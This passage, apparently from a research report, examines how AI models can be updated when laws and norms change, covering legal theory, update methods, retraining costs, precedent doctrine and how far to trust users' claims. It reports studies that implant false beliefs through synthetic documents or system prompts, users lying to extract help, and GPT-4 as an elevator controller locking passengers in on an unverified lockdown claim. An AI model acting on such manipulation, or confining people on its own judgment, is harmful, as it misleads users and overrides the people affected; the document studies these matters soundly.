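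Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, gives a different reason to learn from law. He thinks it can act as a "coach" for AI systems as well as an "umpire", because it has dealt for centuries with problems such as what an agent owes to the person it serves. For example, an AI assistant could learn from the duty of loyalty to book the hotel room that suits its user rather than the one that earns its developer a higher commission. If law is worth learning from because of this long experience, a recent reversal may bind a model without yet being worth learning from.

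### The argument from stability

People sign leases, choose jobs and start businesses assuming the rules will stay roughly the same. A model that responded to every new ruling could unsettle those plans, and whoever controlled the rulings could change the behaviour of millions of agents at once. On this argument, it is safer for models to change slowly.

O'Keefe and colleagues take the second danger seriously. They imagine a single district judge whose interpretation of a law would apply to every law-following agent. As agents took on more important work, people would put more pressure on such judges, and even an honest judge's mistake would do more harm than it could in a decentralised system. They suggest a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

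Gennaioli and Shleifer offer some support for stability. When judges in the dog-bite model can only overrule, the law is equally efficient on average whether they change it constantly or never. They say a bad but stable law may then be preferable, since people can at least predict it.

A model that is slow to accept changes preserves old wrongs. An employee in 2010 might discover that an unfair pay decision years earlier had reduced every salary payment since. Under the Ledbetter Act of 2009, each payment started a new period for filing a complaint. A model that waited several years before accepting this change would tell her that she was too late, and she might lose her claim by believing it.

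Another problem with the argument is that keeping a model's advice stable does not keep the law stable. Once Congress changed the filing period, employers and employees had to plan around the new one, and a model that kept giving the old advice would have made that harder. Courts already consider how far people have relied on a precedent before overruling it, so a further delay by the model would count the same concern twice.

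The worry about sudden capture is more persuasive. But a delay slows reforms as much as abuses of power, and it helps only if the old norms were better than the new ones.

Complete obedience could slow the law's development. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, and Kolt and colleagues warn about AI systems that never contest an established interpretation. Courts often reconsider a rule because someone broke it and then defended the breach. If agents handled most transactions and always followed the current interpretation, courts might get fewer of these cases. A model could offset this a little by following a rule itself while helping users challenge it in court.

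### Fixed and evolving meaning

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) compares a judge's precedents to a model's training data. Judges and models both extend past patterns to new situations, and they need values to choose when those patterns allow several answers. Caputo asks how much the past should bind the present, a question legal theorists have long disagreed about.

Originalists hold that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Supporters of evolving meaning, including the European judges who call their human rights convention a "living instrument", interpret the text by present conditions. The same choice arises for a developer's specification if people come to understand its unchanged wording differently.

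Suppose a specification from 2024 forbids a model from revealing "private information". Most people at the time consider a home address in a public directory public, but by 2034 most consider it private.

| | Fixed meaning | Evolving meaning |
|---|---|---|
| May the model give out the address in 2034? | Yes, until the developer edits the specification | No |
| Who changes the norm? | The developer | The public, by changing how it understands the words |
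| What does the model need to know? | How people understood "private" in 2024 | How people understand it now |
| What is the main risk? | Users get behaviour they no longer find acceptable | Behaviour changes although nobody decided to change it |

The two theories differ less over new technology. If somebody invents a device that reads a person's mood from across a street, its readings can count as private information under both theories, even though nobody had such a device in mind in 2024.

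Fixed meaning is easier to defend for a specification than for the US Constitution. Amending the Constitution is extremely hard, so evolving interpretation may be the only practical way to adapt it. A developer can reword its specification directly, as OpenAI did throughout its Model Spec in October 2026.

But a fixed reading requires evidence of what the words originally meant. Legislatures leave records of their debates, but *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who write principles for AI systems leave nothing comparable. Retraining makes this worse because a new version learns from newer text and may understand "private" in the newer way, even if the specification is unchanged. The developer then gets an evolving interpretation without choosing it, while an older version still in service keeps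 the original meaning.

He and colleagues also tested how consistently models interpret such principles. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five models judge whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. When a broad and a narrow reading led to opposite verdicts, the models usually favoured the broad one.

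The researchers then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the models to interpret them using one of twelve methods adapted from law. Disagreement generally fell, although only a few methods helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The models could still agree on a wrong reading, and the experiment compared broad meanings with narrow ones, not old with new ones. Even so, the result suggests that a developer should state whether a rule's words keep their original meaning, because different models may otherwise choose differently.

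### Three changes as tests

The Supreme Court recognized a right to same-sex marriage throughout the United States in 2015 and withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. For a more doubtful change, suppose a president declares an emergency after a cyberattack and orders an agency to freeze the bank accounts of everyone on a list, without a court hearing. Congress has not approved the decree, no court has ruled on it, and the agency uses an AI agent to carry out its orders.

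| Argument | Same-sex marriage | Abortion | Emergency decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Follow the ruling | Follow the ruling | Follow it only if the president had the power to issue it |
| Improvement | Follow the ruling if the new right is an improvement | Follow the ruling if *Roe* was a mistake | No reason to follow it yet |
| Stability | Follow the ruling, because couples will plan around it | Follow the ruling in giving advice, because courts no longer protect people who rely on *Roe* | Wait for a court |
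| Fixed meaning | Follow the ruling, even if the Court misread the text | Follow the ruling, even if the Court misread the text | Ask what emergency powers covered when they were adopted |
| Evolving meaning | Follow the ruling, even if the Court misread the text | Follow the ruling, even if the Court misread the text | Ask what emergency powers cover under present conditions |

The two theories of meaning lead to the same answer on the Court's rulings because they concern how judges should decide, and other people are subject to the decision either way. As Caputo notes, the majority in the 2022 case wrote that following precedent was "not an inexorable command", while the dissenting justices accused it of abandoning a principle central to the rule of law. A lawyer who agreed with the dissent would still have had to warn a patient that her state could now enforce an abortion ban.

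There is broad agreement, then, that a model should describe the new law accurately. Only the argument from improvement says to follow a ruling only if the change was good, and even its supporters are unlikely to want a model to misinform the patient. The arguments lead to different conclusions about what else the model should do. The argument from authority gives it a reason not to help someone break a state's ban, but a person who considers the ban unjust will raise the same objection they would raise to any unjust law. In states that still allow abortion, the ruling does not require the model to refuse any help it gave before.

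A model can also describe the decree fairly easily, telling people what it orders, what the penalties are, and that its legality is in doubt. Carrying out the decree is much harder to justify. Predicting a court's decision may not help, because some disputes about executive power never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether a law requiring government agents to refuse illegal orders would interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. Reading the law as evolving in meaning doesn't settle the matter either, since modern conditions could be a reason for wider emergency powers or for stricter limits on them.

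*Law-Following AI* quotes a suggestion from the forecast *AI 2027* that, in a constitutional crisis, military AI systems could either follow their best interpretation of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers. The agency's agent could similarly refer the order to a human official, who could ask a judge. None of the arguments clearly supports freezing the accounts before then.

Acting too quickly can harm people even when the emergency is real. He and colleagues had GPT-4 play the controller of an elevator whose earlier passengers had mentioned a government lockdown during a deadly epidemic. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in for their own safety, though it had only the passengers' word that the order existed. Waiting can also do harm. If the cyberattack is still going on, the attackers may empty the accounts while the agent waits for a judge.

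## Ways to bring a model's norms up to date

A developer who wants a model to follow a change in the law can train it on newer text, edit its weights directly, connect it to a database of current law, or give it a written rule to read with every question. *Chevron* is a useful test of these methods because other rules depended on it. Consider a model with a 2023 training cutoff, which learned that courts accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* ended that practice in 2024. After an update, the model should answer these questions correctly:

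- Must a court accept the agency's reasonable interpretation? The answer has changed from yes to no.
- Can an agency replace a court's earlier interpretation of an unclear statute with its own? The Supreme Court allowed this in *Brand X* (2005) because of *Chevron*. Without *Chevron*, the answer is almost certainly no.
- Is the 1984 ruling on the Clean Air Act in *Chevron* itself still a precedent? It was, and it still is.

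### Further training on new text

In continued pretraining, a developer collects text from after the cutoff, usually mixes in older text, and resumes training from the existing weights. Some post-training normally follows, because new pretraining can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, as *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) warns. This method can change any of the weights and so affect everything the model does, but the developer has little control over which rules the model picks up.

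Retraining a model is slow. People have to write about a change before a model can learn from their text, and then the developer has to train and test the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 came out about three months after its knowledge cutoff. *TiC-LM* (2025) reports that continued pretraining gives results competitive with retraining from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation, provided that the developer keeps replaying older data.

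In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six small models with downloadable weights, using web pages collected after each model's cutoff and a single machine with eight graphics processors. They tested the models on questions drawn from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for events after the cutoff rose by 0.043 on average, and five of the six models improved. Each model's average score on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original.

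Many individual answers changed in ways these averages don't show. OLMo 2 7B, which gained the most, corrected 25.3% of its true-or-false answers about events after the cutoff, but it also got 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of those earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Still, a developer who updated a legal model this way would need to retest it on rules that had not changed.

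New text about *Loper Bright* would probably teach the model about *Brand X* too, since lawyers wrote about the ruling's consequences. But only about 30–40% of the web addresses in the collections that Öncel and colleagues used were new, and the rest were already in earlier collections. Repeating those pages probably helped the models retain what they had learned, but it would also show a legal model many old explanations of *Chevron*. Training on text from after a change therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the change correctly. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 got 70% on ten Indian cases involving a 2018 amendment and related developments, compared with 100% on two sets of cases about older contract doctrine.

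A developer can avoid waiting for commentary by having another model write it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treated an invented fact as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly because the model otherwise brought up the fact in unrelated conversations. The trained models used most of the invented facts in related tasks and defended them when challenged, except for some that contradicted basic knowledge. Variety in the documents was important, so for *Loper Bright* a developer could have a model write memos, exam answers and mock judgments that apply the new rule, including some that correctly rely on the 1984 ruling it overturned.

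### Editing a rule in the weights

Model editing replaces a single association without a new training run. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the ROME method treats part of the network as a memory in which a key retrieves a value. The editor writes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "the best temperature for baking a cake is 350°F". ROME calculates a small change to the weights so that the same subject leads to a different object, such as 450°F. MEMIT, a related method, spreads several such changes over more than one layer. Since the developer doesn't need to collect new text, they could in principle edit a model on the day of a ruling.

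Editing a fact in a model often fails to change what the model says about the fact's consequences. Slocum and colleagues tested a newer method, AlphaEdit, with 24 invented facts. They gave the edited models tasks in which the fact mattered, such as writing the code for a smart oven. Editing often implanted one aspect of a fact but did not produce a consistent set of beliefs around it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 5,000 edits in which methods that change the weights scored below 50% on facts linked to the edited ones.

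An editor could change what the model associates with unclear statutes from "courts defer to the agency" to "courts decide for themselves". The model might then answer a direct question about deference correctly but still tell an agency that it can replace a court's interpretation, because the training text on *Brand X* uses different words and concerns a different case. The editor would have to find and edit each consequence separately, and edits can become less reliable as they accumulate.

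### Retrieving current law

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds the best matches to the text the model receives. The model's weights stay the same. An update takes effect as soon as somebody adds the new document, so the delay can be less than a day. The developer pays to maintain the collection and to process the extra text for every answer.

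Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much the contents of a searchable legal collection affect models' scores. They gave 13 models with downloadable weights a search tool, first over current Thai statutes and then over the statutes in force on the date of each case. Using the correct versions raised the average score by 0.11 points out of 10 for cases under law that the legislature later amended, and by 0.47 for cases under repealed law. When the researchers gave the models the right sections directly, the gains were 0.25 and 0.79.

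The search tool causes much of this difference. Even when it searched the correct collection, it found the sections the court relied on only 48% of the time. Muse Glimmer, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on cases under repealed law, while models that rarely searched gained nothing.

A search about an unclear safety statute could easily miss *Loper Bright*, which concerned fishing. It might return the statute, the agency's interpretation and several older judgments that upheld similar interpretations under *Chevron*. These documents are all genuine, but the model could not tell from them that courts had changed their method. *Brand X* is a harder case because its text contains no notice that *Chevron*, the decision it relied on, has been overruled, so someone has to add that warning to the database.

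### Giving the model a written rule

The developer, or a business that uses the model, can also put the change into the system prompt. For *Loper Bright*, the instruction might read, "Since 28 June 2024, US federal courts decide for themselves what an unclear statute means." Writing the instruction takes minutes, though testing it may take days. It affects only conversations that include it, but in those the model receives the rule without having to search for it. The system prompt gets longer with every change, however, and could not hold the thousands of amendments that a legal database can.

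The model also has to work out which of its other conclusions depended on the old rule. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a simple selection task. A candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. The researchers gave B both priority and the highest score, asked who should win, then withdrew B's priority and asked again. B should still win, now because of its score.

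Ten models all answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the winner should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. They often dropped the conclusion when one of the reasons for it was withdrawn. When the models first wrote a short explanation, their accuracy in cases where the winner should stay the same rose to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising accuracy in such cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four sets of tasks.

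Telling a model that *Chevron* is no longer good law resembles this withdrawal. The model may also discard the 1984 ruling on the Clean Air Act, even though that ruling has separate support because the Court kept such rulings as precedents. Withdrawing a rule in the prompt may therefore change too much, while editing tends to change too little. An instruction should list the main consequences that have changed and those that remain: "An agency cannot replace a court's interpretation. Earlier rulings that particular agency actions were lawful are still precedents."

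### The methods compared on the same statutes

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared all of these approaches on law. Law students rewrote 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code and, for each one, wrote a question whose answer changed with the new wording. The four models had already been trained on the real statutes. The table shows how often the models correctly applied the rewritten articles to a legal scenario.

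| Method | BaiChuan2 | ChatGLM3 | ChatLaw | LegalAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 42.2% | 41.7% | 27.2% | 37.2% |
| Further training on the new articles | 44.4% | 40.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Editing with ROME | 0% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieval by matching words | 45.0% | 40.6% | 22.8% | 35.0% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 64.4% | 49.4% | 45.0% | 43.9% |

After further training, three of the models could recite between 77% and 94% of the new articles word for word, but they applied them hardly better than before. The researchers had trained them only to recite, so this result fits the finding of Slocum and colleagues that varied documents matter. The editing method ROME damaged three of the models so badly that they no longer followed instructions. ROME was built for short facts, and these articles averaged 124 Chinese characters.

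These models are several generations old, and current ones would surely be better at retrieval and at applying a text. The gap between reciting a rule and applying it is probably the more lasting result, because it comes from the tasks in the training examples.

### When the supplied text contradicts the weights

Retrieval and written rules leave the old norm in the weights, so the model receives text that conflicts with what it learned. Slocum and colleagues tested this kind of conflict by giving models invented facts, using the most convincing prompts they could find for each. The models generally used the facts in their work, but often gave them up when another model argued against them or when instructed to question them. The models' internal activity also differed from their activity with facts learned in training.

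Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, similarly found that when the unmodified Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its system prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They then trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each with the relevant fact in the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that used a new fact as if it were the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. The trained model still abandoned a false fact more easily when challenged than models trained on one particular fact did.

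A legal assistant that names its source is more useful than one that doesn't, because the user can check it. A more worrying weakness is that the model may go back to *Chevron* if a user replies that every textbook requires deference to agencies. Both studies used false facts, which a model has good reason to doubt, so it may hold to a real ruling more firmly. But *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, LawShift, in which models given amended statutes fell back on outdated concepts from their training. Developers could train models to trust supplied text more, but this would also make them easier to mislead with a false report that the law had changed.

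### How often to retrain

Since only changes to the weights remove the old norm, a developer has to decide how often to make them. Suppose each retraining costs C, the hazard is h, and the developer and its users would lose L per year if every norm in the model were stale. Retraining every T years costs C/T per year. The stale share starts at zero and grows by about h each year, so it reaches h·T just before the next retraining and averages half of that. The total is therefore:

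cost per year = C/T + h·L·T/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when its rate of change, −C/T² + h·L/2, is zero, which gives:

T = √(2C/(h·L))

Suppose L is 50 times C. At a hazard of 4.2%, the rate at which appeals courts' citations decline, the best interval is √(2/(50 × 0.042)), or about one year. At 0.014%, slightly more than the rate of Supreme Court overrulings, it is about seventeen years. At 1.2%, the Thai figure for statutes, it is 1.8 years.

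A small error in the estimated hazard adds little to the total cost. If the true hazard is four times the estimate, the developer waits twice as long as it should to retrain, which raises the total cost by only 25%. But the plausible hazards for law differ by a factor of hundreds. Retraining every year when the true hazard is 0.014% costs between eight and nine times the minimum, as does retraining every seventeen years when the true hazard is 4.2%.

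Training data is already somewhat old when a model is released. If it is D years old, the yearly loss rises by h·L·D however often the developer retrains, so the delay doesn't change the best interval. The large developers release new models at least yearly to improve the models' abilities. The extra cost of updating norms at the same time may be small, in which case the best interval is shorter than the formula gives for a full retraining.

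### Updating when the law changes

Courts and legislatures announce most legal changes, so a developer can respond to each one instead of waiting for the next retraining. If retraining costs $1 million, L is $50 million and the hazard is 1.2%, the best fixed schedule is to retrain every 1.8 years, which costs about $1.1 million a year in retraining and stale answers. If 100 relevant changes occur each year, and a lawyer can add each one to a database or system prompt and test it for $2,000, the updates cost $200,000 a year. Stale answers cost another $12,000 a year if each update takes a week.

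This assumes that every update works. If a tenth fail and those norms stay stale until the next retraining, the developer should still retrain, but only about every 5.8 years. The two methods together would cost about $560,000 a year, roughly half the cost of the fixed schedule alone. The prices are invented, and the result would reverse if the work on each change cost much more than about $7,500.

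Updating a model in response to announcements also suits the uneven pace of legal change. A model updated every 1.8 years would keep applying *Chevron* for an average of eleven months after *Loper Bright* overruled it, and for almost two years at most. A developer who watched the Court's decisions could have added a written rule within days. The developer would also have to watch statutes, because Congress can displace a precedent without naming it.

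Moral norms rarely change on a particular day. A developer could repeat an opinion poll and update the model when the result clearly changed, but polls of ordinary size can take about two and a half years to detect a gradual shift, which is longer than the fixed interval between updates in the example. There would also be no official text to put in the database. For social norms, it is therefore probably better to retrain the model regularly with recent examples and run larger polls on subjects where opinion seems to be changing.

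Wu and colleagues' survey similarly lists values as something developers can update by continual training but not by retrieval or editing. This is too strict for written rules, since a system prompt clearly changed how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views. However, people can write instructions only about changes they have noticed.

### How much contrary experience a model needs

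Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse how long a learned disposition lasts after the environment starts to reward the opposite. Their agent repeatedly has to choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. It counts how often the environment has rewarded each choice. After m observations in favour of the rule and n against it, the probability that the agent breaks the rule is:

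(a + n)/(a + b + m + n)

Here a and b represent the agent's starting assumptions. If they are equal, the probability reaches one half when n equals m, so undoing a disposition takes as many contrary observations as it took to form it. The agent starts to occasionally break the rule much earlier than that, as the table shows for a = b = 1.

| Observations that formed the disposition | Contrary observations needed to reverse it | First violation more likely than not after |
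|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Brennan and colleagues are mainly concerned with protecting good behaviour. They imagine an agent that learns to respect a rule among people and then trains in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. But the same arithmetic applies if people have changed their minds about the rule. An agent with 1,000 observations of the old norm would follow it more often than the new one until it had seen 1,000 observations of the new one.

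An agent with a shorter memory adapts faster. If each observation moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result, seven contrary observations are enough to reverse any disposition. Such an agent can follow a changing society, but it never settles when people's judgments are mixed, and a short period of bad training can undo what it has learned. Brennan and colleagues conclude that whether a shorter or longer memory works better depends on how much the environment changes.

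A built-in prohibition avoids corruption altogether but cannot respond to evidence that it is wrong. In one framework, the environment copies agents that take the rewarded action and removes the others. If people approve of the prohibited action 5% of the time, every agent with the prohibition is removed after an average of 20 encounters. A strong starting assumption is a compromise, because enough evidence can still reverse it. If the assumption carries the weight of 10,000 observations in favour of the rule, and the agent has seen 100 more, it would take about 10,100 contrary observations to reverse the disposition.

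These results concern an agent that learns by counting examples, and large language models learn less evenly. Bhatia and colleagues saw a small model move most of the way to a neutral stance on immigration within the first 9% of its training steps. Post-training may therefore give recent examples more weight than older ones. If so, a developer can correct an outdated attitude fairly quickly after noticing it, but later training on outdated examples can bring it back just as quickly.

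### Revising the specification

A developer's specification, which determines the behaviour that post-training rewards, can also go out of date. To put a revision into effect, the developer rewrites the text, prepares or rates example answers according to the new wording, then trains and tests a new version of the model. Until then, the revised specification describes behaviour that the available models may not show. OpenAI acknowledged such a gap when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026.

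Anthropic has also replaced its constitution. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original 2023 version was short, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and gave little guidance on how to resolve conflicts between its values. The 2026 version tries to provide that guidance and no longer incorporates those texts. A principle copied from another document can become outdated because it doesn't change when that document does. Leaving out borrowed text avoids this problem, but longer guidance contains more statements that may need revision later.

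Hard rules in a specification resemble the prohibitions that Brennan and colleagues describe, since users cannot override them. They work best where a single violation would do severe harm and opinion is unlikely to change. A hard rule about manners would be a poor choice, because only the developer could correct it if manners changed.

Kolt and colleagues note that some systems can look up a specification and reason about it before they answer. A revision could then reach a model already in use. Otherwise, an existing version keeps the dispositions it learned from the earlier specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, came out before the revised constitution and stayed in service until the end of November 2026. A developer can change the model's instructions on its own website in the meantime, but businesses that build on the model write their own system prompts and may never add the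 correction.

Developers have even less control over models with downloadable weights. They can publish a new version, but they cannot change or recall copies that people already have. A company could keep using a 2023 model, trained when *Chevron* was still good law, indefinitely.

Anyone who holds the weights can use all four methods without the developer's help. Öncel and colleagues used one of them, further training, on six open-weight models. They also found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, can match full training while using much less memory. But each user would have to notice that the law or values had changed and then do the work, and many probably won't. The same access lets people train a model away from its original norms, whether or not those norms are out of date.

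## Whose word a model should take that a norm has changed

Every method of updating a model depends on somebody correctly reporting that a norm has changed. These reports come from courts, businesses, web pages and users, and some will be wrong. American judges face a similar problem when a higher court's precedent seems to be losing its authority but nobody has overruled it.

### How lower courts treat a dying precedent

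Under the authority model, a lower court follows a higher court's precedent until the higher court overrules it. Under the prediction model, the lower court decides a case as it expects the higher court would decide it now.

The US Supreme Court chose the authority model in *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express, Inc* (1989), a case about investors who had agreed to settle disputes with their broker by arbitration rather than in court. They lost money and sued anyway. A 1953 precedent, *Wilko v. Swan*, supported their right to sue, but the court of appeals enforced the agreement because it thought later decisions had reduced *Wilko* to "obsolescence". Five of the nine justices upheld that result and overruled *Wilko*. They also instructed appeals courts to follow any precedent that directly applies, even if later cases have rejected its reasoning, "leaving to this Court the prerogative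 of overruling its own decisions". Under that rule, the appeals court should have followed *Wilko*, even though it had correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would overrule it.

The Court repeated the instruction in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997). It added that lower courts should not conclude that its recent cases had overruled an earlier one by implication.

The prediction model also has supporters. According to Bradley and Grove (2025), the legal scholar Evan Caminker defended it in 1994 under narrow conditions. A judge who predicts well avoids being reversed and may spare the parties an appeal. In 1940 the Supreme Court allowed schools to make children salute the flag. Two years later a district court refused to follow that ruling, partly because four of the justices who had taken part in it had since said publicly that it was unsound. The Supreme Court overruled its 1940 decision in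 1943.

Other predictions have failed. Many observers thought that later decisions had undermined a 1917 rule on when companies consent to being sued in a state, but the Supreme Court kept it in 2023. A 1993 law review article was titled "Lemon Is Dead", but the Court applied the *Lemon* test again that year. Experts have also made the opposite mistake. Two scholars wrote in 2021 that the Court was unlikely to overrule *Chevron* outright, and in 2024 it did. The Court's membership may also change before a case reaches it.

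Bradley and Grove also object to prediction on principle. They agree with the legal scholar Michael Dorf that it reduces law to the views of whoever sits on the high court at the time. It also deprives the Supreme Court of independent advice, because lower courts guess what the Court would decide instead of giving their own view. The Court could not correct many bad predictions. It decided about 60 cases in its 2023 term, while the lower federal courts decided more than 400,000 in roughly a year.

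### What appeals courts did with three doctrines

Bradley and Grove searched for federal appeals decisions on three disfavoured doctrines and coded a sample for each doctrine to find out which model judges follow in practice.

| Doctrine and period | Decisions found | Decisions coded | What the appeals courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lemon*, 1971–2023 | 366 | Every fifth | Applied the test steadily until 2022 |
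| *Bivens*, 1971–2023 | 1,610 | Every tenth to 2014, then every fifth | Accepted a smaller share of claims from the mid-1990s, and far fewer claims after the Supreme Court changed the test in 2017 |
| *Chevron*, 2013–2023 | 288 | Every fifth | Kept deferring to agencies, but noticeably less often from about 2021 |

The study concluded that lower courts rarely predict. A typical 2018 opinion noted that *Chevron* "is open to question, but it is the law". The appointing president's party made no substantial difference, but the study coded only about 73 decisions on *Lemon* and 58 on *Chevron*, so it could easily have missed a small one.

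Some judges may have been predicting changes in the law without saying so. Before 2017, appeals courts often dismissed *Bivens* claims as untimely or meritless, and so avoided deciding whether the remedy was available. The late drop in deference under *Chevron* may have another explanation, since the government seems to have relied on the doctrine less often.

A few judges openly counted justices' votes. In a 2019 case about a cross on public land, six justices rejected the *Lemon* test for such displays, but in several separate opinions. One appeals court added up the votes and declared *Lemon* dead, "sort of". In earlier decades, judges had kept applying the test even when five or more justices had criticised it separately.

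### Which signals should count

Bradley and Grove propose a version of the authority model that they call the decisional authority model. Under this model, lower courts should consider later Supreme Court decisions as well as the original precedent, but they should count only two of the five signals of disfavour, and only when those signals appear in binding decisions.

| Signal | May a lower court use it? | Reason |
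|---|---|---|
| The justices criticise the precedent | Only if a majority opinion does so | A few justices cannot change the law on their own |
| The Court distinguishes or narrows it | Yes | The later decision is also binding law |
| The Court stops citing it | No | The Court ignored *Lemon* for years at a time and then used it again |
| Decisions in related areas conflict with it | No | The Court may keep both rules, as it did in 2023 with the rule on suing companies |
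| The Court abandons the method behind it | No | The Court does not use one method consistently in every field |

A lower court that is unsure whether a precedent still holds should presume that it does. It can follow the precedent and criticise it in the same opinion, which gives the Supreme Court a reason to reconsider.

This division is sensible, but a narrow reading of a precedent can be hard to tell from a prediction. In March 2025, a panel of three appeals judges in Washington voted two to one to let the president dismiss members of two agencies despite *Humphrey's Executor*. The dissenting judge wrote that the court's job was not to "play jurisprudential weather forecasters". Ten days later the full court reversed the decision. A judge from the panel's majority replied that he had only read the precedent narrowly, as recent Supreme Court cases required. That summer, NPR reports, a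 lower court relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to rule that the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter was unlawful.

A lower court can be criticized even when it follows precedent. In 2021 an appeals court applied an offshoot of the *Lemon* test to a football coach's prayers, as its precedents seemed to require, and the Supreme Court faulted it for this in *Kennedy*. The judges hadn't noticed that *Lemon* had been overruled, because no one had announced it.

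### Where the comparison with an AI system breaks down

An AI system built on the authority model would keep applying a norm until the body responsible changed it. For law, that body is usually a court or legislature, and for a specification it is the developer. A system built on the prediction model would apply the norm it expected that body to adopt now.

Unlike a judge who follows the authority model, a language model without a search tool cannot look up this morning's rulings, so it may keep following a precedent long after the Court has overruled it.

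Judges also get help from the parties' lawyers, who have a reason to point out any recent change that favours their side and can expose the other side's false claims. A model usually has only one person's account, and that person may want a particular answer. If a judge still gets the law wrong, the losing party can often appeal. A user who gets an outdated answer from a model has no similar way to appeal, and the model may be giving the same answer to thousands of others.

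These differences make a model's predictions more useful than a judge's in one respect. A judge knows that the precedent is still in force and predicts only whether the Supreme Court will overrule it, while a model may also have to estimate whether the Court has already done so. Estimating whether something has already happened takes no power away from the Court, so the objection to overruling a precedent early doesn't apply. The signals that Bradley and Grove rule out for judges, such as silence and criticism in separate opinions, are good evidence for this estimate.

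Someone also has to decide which country's law applies before a model can follow current law, and Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice. For most social norms, the best source a model has may be a user describing their own community, for example by explaining how people in it prefer to be addressed.

### How far to believe a user who reports a change

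If a model cannot search and a user says that a rule has changed since the model's training cutoff, the claim is more likely to be true if such rules change often. The model can therefore use the estimates of staleness as a prior, meaning the probability it would give to a change before hearing the claim.

Assume that if the rule has changed, a user in this position reports it 90% of the time, and that if it hasn't, the user wrongly reports a change 1% of the time. With p as the prior, Bayes' rule gives:

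probability that the claim is true = 0.9·p / (0.9·p + 0.01·(1 − p))

A prior of 0.03% lies between the two estimates, based on Supreme Court overrulings, of the chance that a precedent changes within two years. At that rate, three of 10,000 precedents would have changed, and users would correctly report about 2.7 of them. They would also wrongly report a change in about 100 of the other 9,997, so only about 3% of their reports of a change would be true.

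With a prior of 8%, which matches the estimate from citations, 800 out of 10,000 rules would have changed. Users would correctly report 720 of those changes and wrongly report that 92 other rules had changed, so 89% of the reports would be true. The model should therefore believe the same kind of claim from the same user in one field but not in another.

| Basis of the prior for two years | Prior | Probability that the claim is true |
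|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court overrulings | 0.03% | 3% |
| Departures from live Supreme Court precedents | 0.9% | 45% |
| Thai statute sections, changes of the rule | 1.3% | 54% |
| Citations by US courts of appeals | 8% | 89% |
| Tax and benefit rules in the three-field example | 39% | 98% |

The claim that a norm has changed is more likely true than false if the prior probability of a change is above about 1.1%. For ordinary statutes, that probability is close to 1.1% after two years, so a small error in the estimated rate at which statutes change could change the conclusion.

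Both reporting rates are invented, and 90% is probably far too high, since most users have not heard of most changes. But the probabilities depend only on the ratio between the two rates, so they would be the same if users reported 9% of true changes and made false reports 0.1% of the time.

A model should also adjust the prior to fit what it knows about the particular rule. The Supreme Court heard argument in *Slaughter* on 8 December 2025, shortly before Claude Fable 5's training data ends. If the law student in the earlier example had said that the Court had overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a prior of 0.03% would have been far too low. Even a cautious prior of 50% would make the student's claim about 99% likely to be true.

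### Deliberate false claims

The calculation assumes that false reports are honest mistakes, rare and unrelated to what the user wants. But someone who wants help with an illegal eviction might claim that the law now allows it, whether or not it does. The next table adds users who would always make the claim. Other users still report changes at the original rates.

| Users who would make the claim regardless | Claim is true, prior of 0.03% | Claim is true, prior of 8% |
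|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 89% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.06% | 14% |
| All | 0.03% | 8% |

If one user in twenty would lie, the 89% falls to 57%. If everyone would make the claim whether or not it was true, hearing it leaves the probability at the prior. Dishonest users can also choose which rule to lie about. They would do best to pick a rule in a field where rules change often, because the model has most reason to believe them there.

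Repetition is weak evidence for the same reason. Two independent reports would be much stronger evidence than one, but reports from ten accounts run by one person, or from ten users who read the same rumour, should count as roughly one.

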